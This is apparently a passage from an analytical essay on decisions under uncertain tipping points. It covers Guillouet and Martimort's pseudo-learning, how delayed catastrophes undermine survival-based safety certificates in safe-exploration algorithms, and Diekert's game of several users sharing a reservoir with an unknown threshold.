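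In one of Guillouet and Martimort's examples, there is a 90 percent chance that the tipping point has already been passed at the start. Otherwise, it lies at a stock of 10. Someone who ignored the future would always act at a level of 2. Someone who knew that the tipping point was at 10 would start at 0.59 to delay reaching it. The uncertain decision maker starts at 1.85, because it is probably too late for caution. After about five units of time without a catastrophe, the probability that the tipping point has been passed is down to 6 percent. From then until the stock reaches 10, the uncertain decision maker is more careful than the one who knew where the tipping point was. Guillouet and Martimort call this updating pseudo-learning, because it comes from surviving and not from observing the tipping point.

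They also find that if the tipping point could be anywhere up to some maximum, a decision maker who gets close to that maximum goes back to ignoring the future, because they have almost certainly passed the tipping point. With the same numbers, the action climbs towards 2. If crossings were visible, a decision maker who had seen none would act at only 0.2 at that stage, because they would still have a great deal to protect.

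Guillouet and Martimort leave outside evidence about the tipping point, such as scientific progress, for future work. An obvious next step would be to add Diekert and colleagues' warning system to either delay model.

### Certificates that expire

When a catastrophe can occur some time after its threshold is crossed, an algorithm that counts survival as proof of safety can certify unsafe levels. Suppose a learner raises the level by 0.05 each period and adds every level it survives to its certified-safe set. The threshold is at 0.4, and after a crossing the catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of occurring in each period. The learner crosses at 0.45 and needs eleven more periods to reach 1. The chance that no catastrophe occurs in that time is 0.9 to the power of 11, or about 31 percent, and in that case the learner certifies the entire range even though more than half of it is unsafe.

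A gauge doesn't help if it is slow. In the reservoir example, the true margin is 0.9 − x and the users assume a Lipschitz constant of 1.5, so from the reading at 0 they certify levels up to 0.6, as before. Now suppose the salt enters slowly, so that after a change the gauge moves only a tenth of the remaining way to its final value each period. One period after the users go to 0.6, it shows 0.84 instead of 0.3. By the slope rule, they then certify levels up to 0.6 + 0.84/1.5 = 1.16, well past the threshold of 0.9, even though the Lipschitz constant is correct and there is no noise. They would have to wait 29 periods for the reading to come within 0.03 of the true margin.

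The natural fix is to attach a legacy to each certificate, meaning the probability that the step has already triggered a catastrophe that hasn't yet appeared. A step with a 5 percent chance of crossing the threshold leaves a legacy of 5 percent. If the average delay is ten periods, the legacy falls below 1 percent after about seventeen quiet periods. The learner would wait until then to treat the new level as safe and build on it. Waiting protects the later steps but doesn't reduce the risk taken in the first.

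No safe-exploration algorithm seems to work this way. Calculating a legacy requires a prior over thresholds, which SafeOpt's theorem is designed not to need. It also requires knowing how long delays tend to be, and a learner that has never seen a catastrophe has no data on that. If experts can name a longest possible delay, the learner could wait that long after each step. Liski and Salanié's three-variable summary also depends on the constant rate λ. With other kinds of delay, the algorithm would have to store the time it first reached each level.

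### Several users, one threshold

Diekert's users share the reservoir. Each gets an equal part of the known safe level and can take more. Anyone who takes more keeps the extra water, but if the total crosses the threshold, everyone loses the reservoir.

When everyone knows where the threshold is, stopping there can be a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no one gains by changing plans alone. With the small example's payoffs, a single owner conserves the reservoir if the threshold is at least 0.05, but for ten users, conserving it is an equilibrium only if the threshold is at least 0.345. Below that, any one of them would gain by taking everything the others leave.

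Diekert finds two kinds of equilibrium when the threshold is unknown. In the aggressive one, which always exists, everybody takes as much as possible at once, because there is no point in holding back when the others don't. In the cautious one, the users take one step together and, if they survive, stay where they are. If the known safe level is already high enough, they don't step at all, and this is also the best outcome for the group. The table applies Diekert's conditions to the small example, with a starting level of 0.

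| Users | Level after the cautious step | Chance of ruin | Combined value | Lowest level at which they would stay put |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.526 | 53% | 5.26 | 0.513 |
| 2 | 0.553 | 55% | 5.25 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 0.632 | 63% | 5.05 | 0.558 |
| 10 | 0.763 | 76% | 4.20 | 0.604 |
| 19 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.667 |

The step grows with the number of users because each user keeps the full gain from extra use but shares the risk with the others. At 0.526, a little more use brings 1 per unit now and lowers expected later value by 1 per unit, so a single owner stops. One of ten users also gets the full 1 now but bears only a tenth of the later loss, so the ten keep going until that loss reaches 10 per unit, at 0.763. With nineteen users, even the cautious plan empties the reservoir. The step still grows if crossing the threshold also forfeits that period's payoff, in which case ten users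 go to 0.59 instead of 0.5.

A third force works the other way, because the person who risks a step doesn't count what the other users gain if it turns out to be safe and they can all benefit from the higher level. Competing firms in Rob's new market move too slowly for this reason. Diekert can't rule out that users of a shared resource sometimes take too small a step, but gives a condition under which they never do. The worked example with a square-root payoff doesn't meet that condition, but the step is still too large there.

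All users prefer the cautious equilibrium, but each has to trust the others to be cautious too. In Diekert's example with ten users, a square-root payoff and a discount factor of 0.8, caution is the better choice over a wide range of starting levels, even for a user who sees a 50 percent chance that all the others will take as much as they can. The threat of ruin does less to encourage caution if the resource doesn't refill, because the users then also compete for a shrinking stock.

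Who bears the cost of crossing a threshold also matters. In a 2020 model by Yi Chen, firms face a common threshold, but only the firm that exceeds it bears the cost. Liski and Salanié mention a two-country version of their model in which one country's promise to stop emitting can persuade the other to stop too. In most models of shared resources, such a promise just leaves more for the other to take. The difference probably arises because the shared legacy grows more slowly when one country stops, and the other is more likely to still have something to protect.

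A safe-exploration algorithm can fail with several users even if none is greedy. In the gauge example, a reading at 0.8 certifies levels up to 0.867, which is correct for a user acting alone. But if two users run the same algorithm on the same reading, each may add 0.067, which takes the total to 0.933, past the 0.9 level at which salt enters.

The users can fix this by dividing the amount certified as safe to take, as long as everyone accepts the split. Rivals who choose their own safety levels face the same problem as the players in Diekert's game. If each of ten users allows a separate 1 percent risk of crossing the threshold, the total risk can reach 10 percent, and any user who accepts a higher risk keeps the extra water while the others bear most of the danger. Nobody seems to have built Diekert's game into a safe-exploration algorithm. The limit would have to apply to the users' combined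 risk, and someone would need the power to enforce it. Users of a shared reservoir often lack that power.
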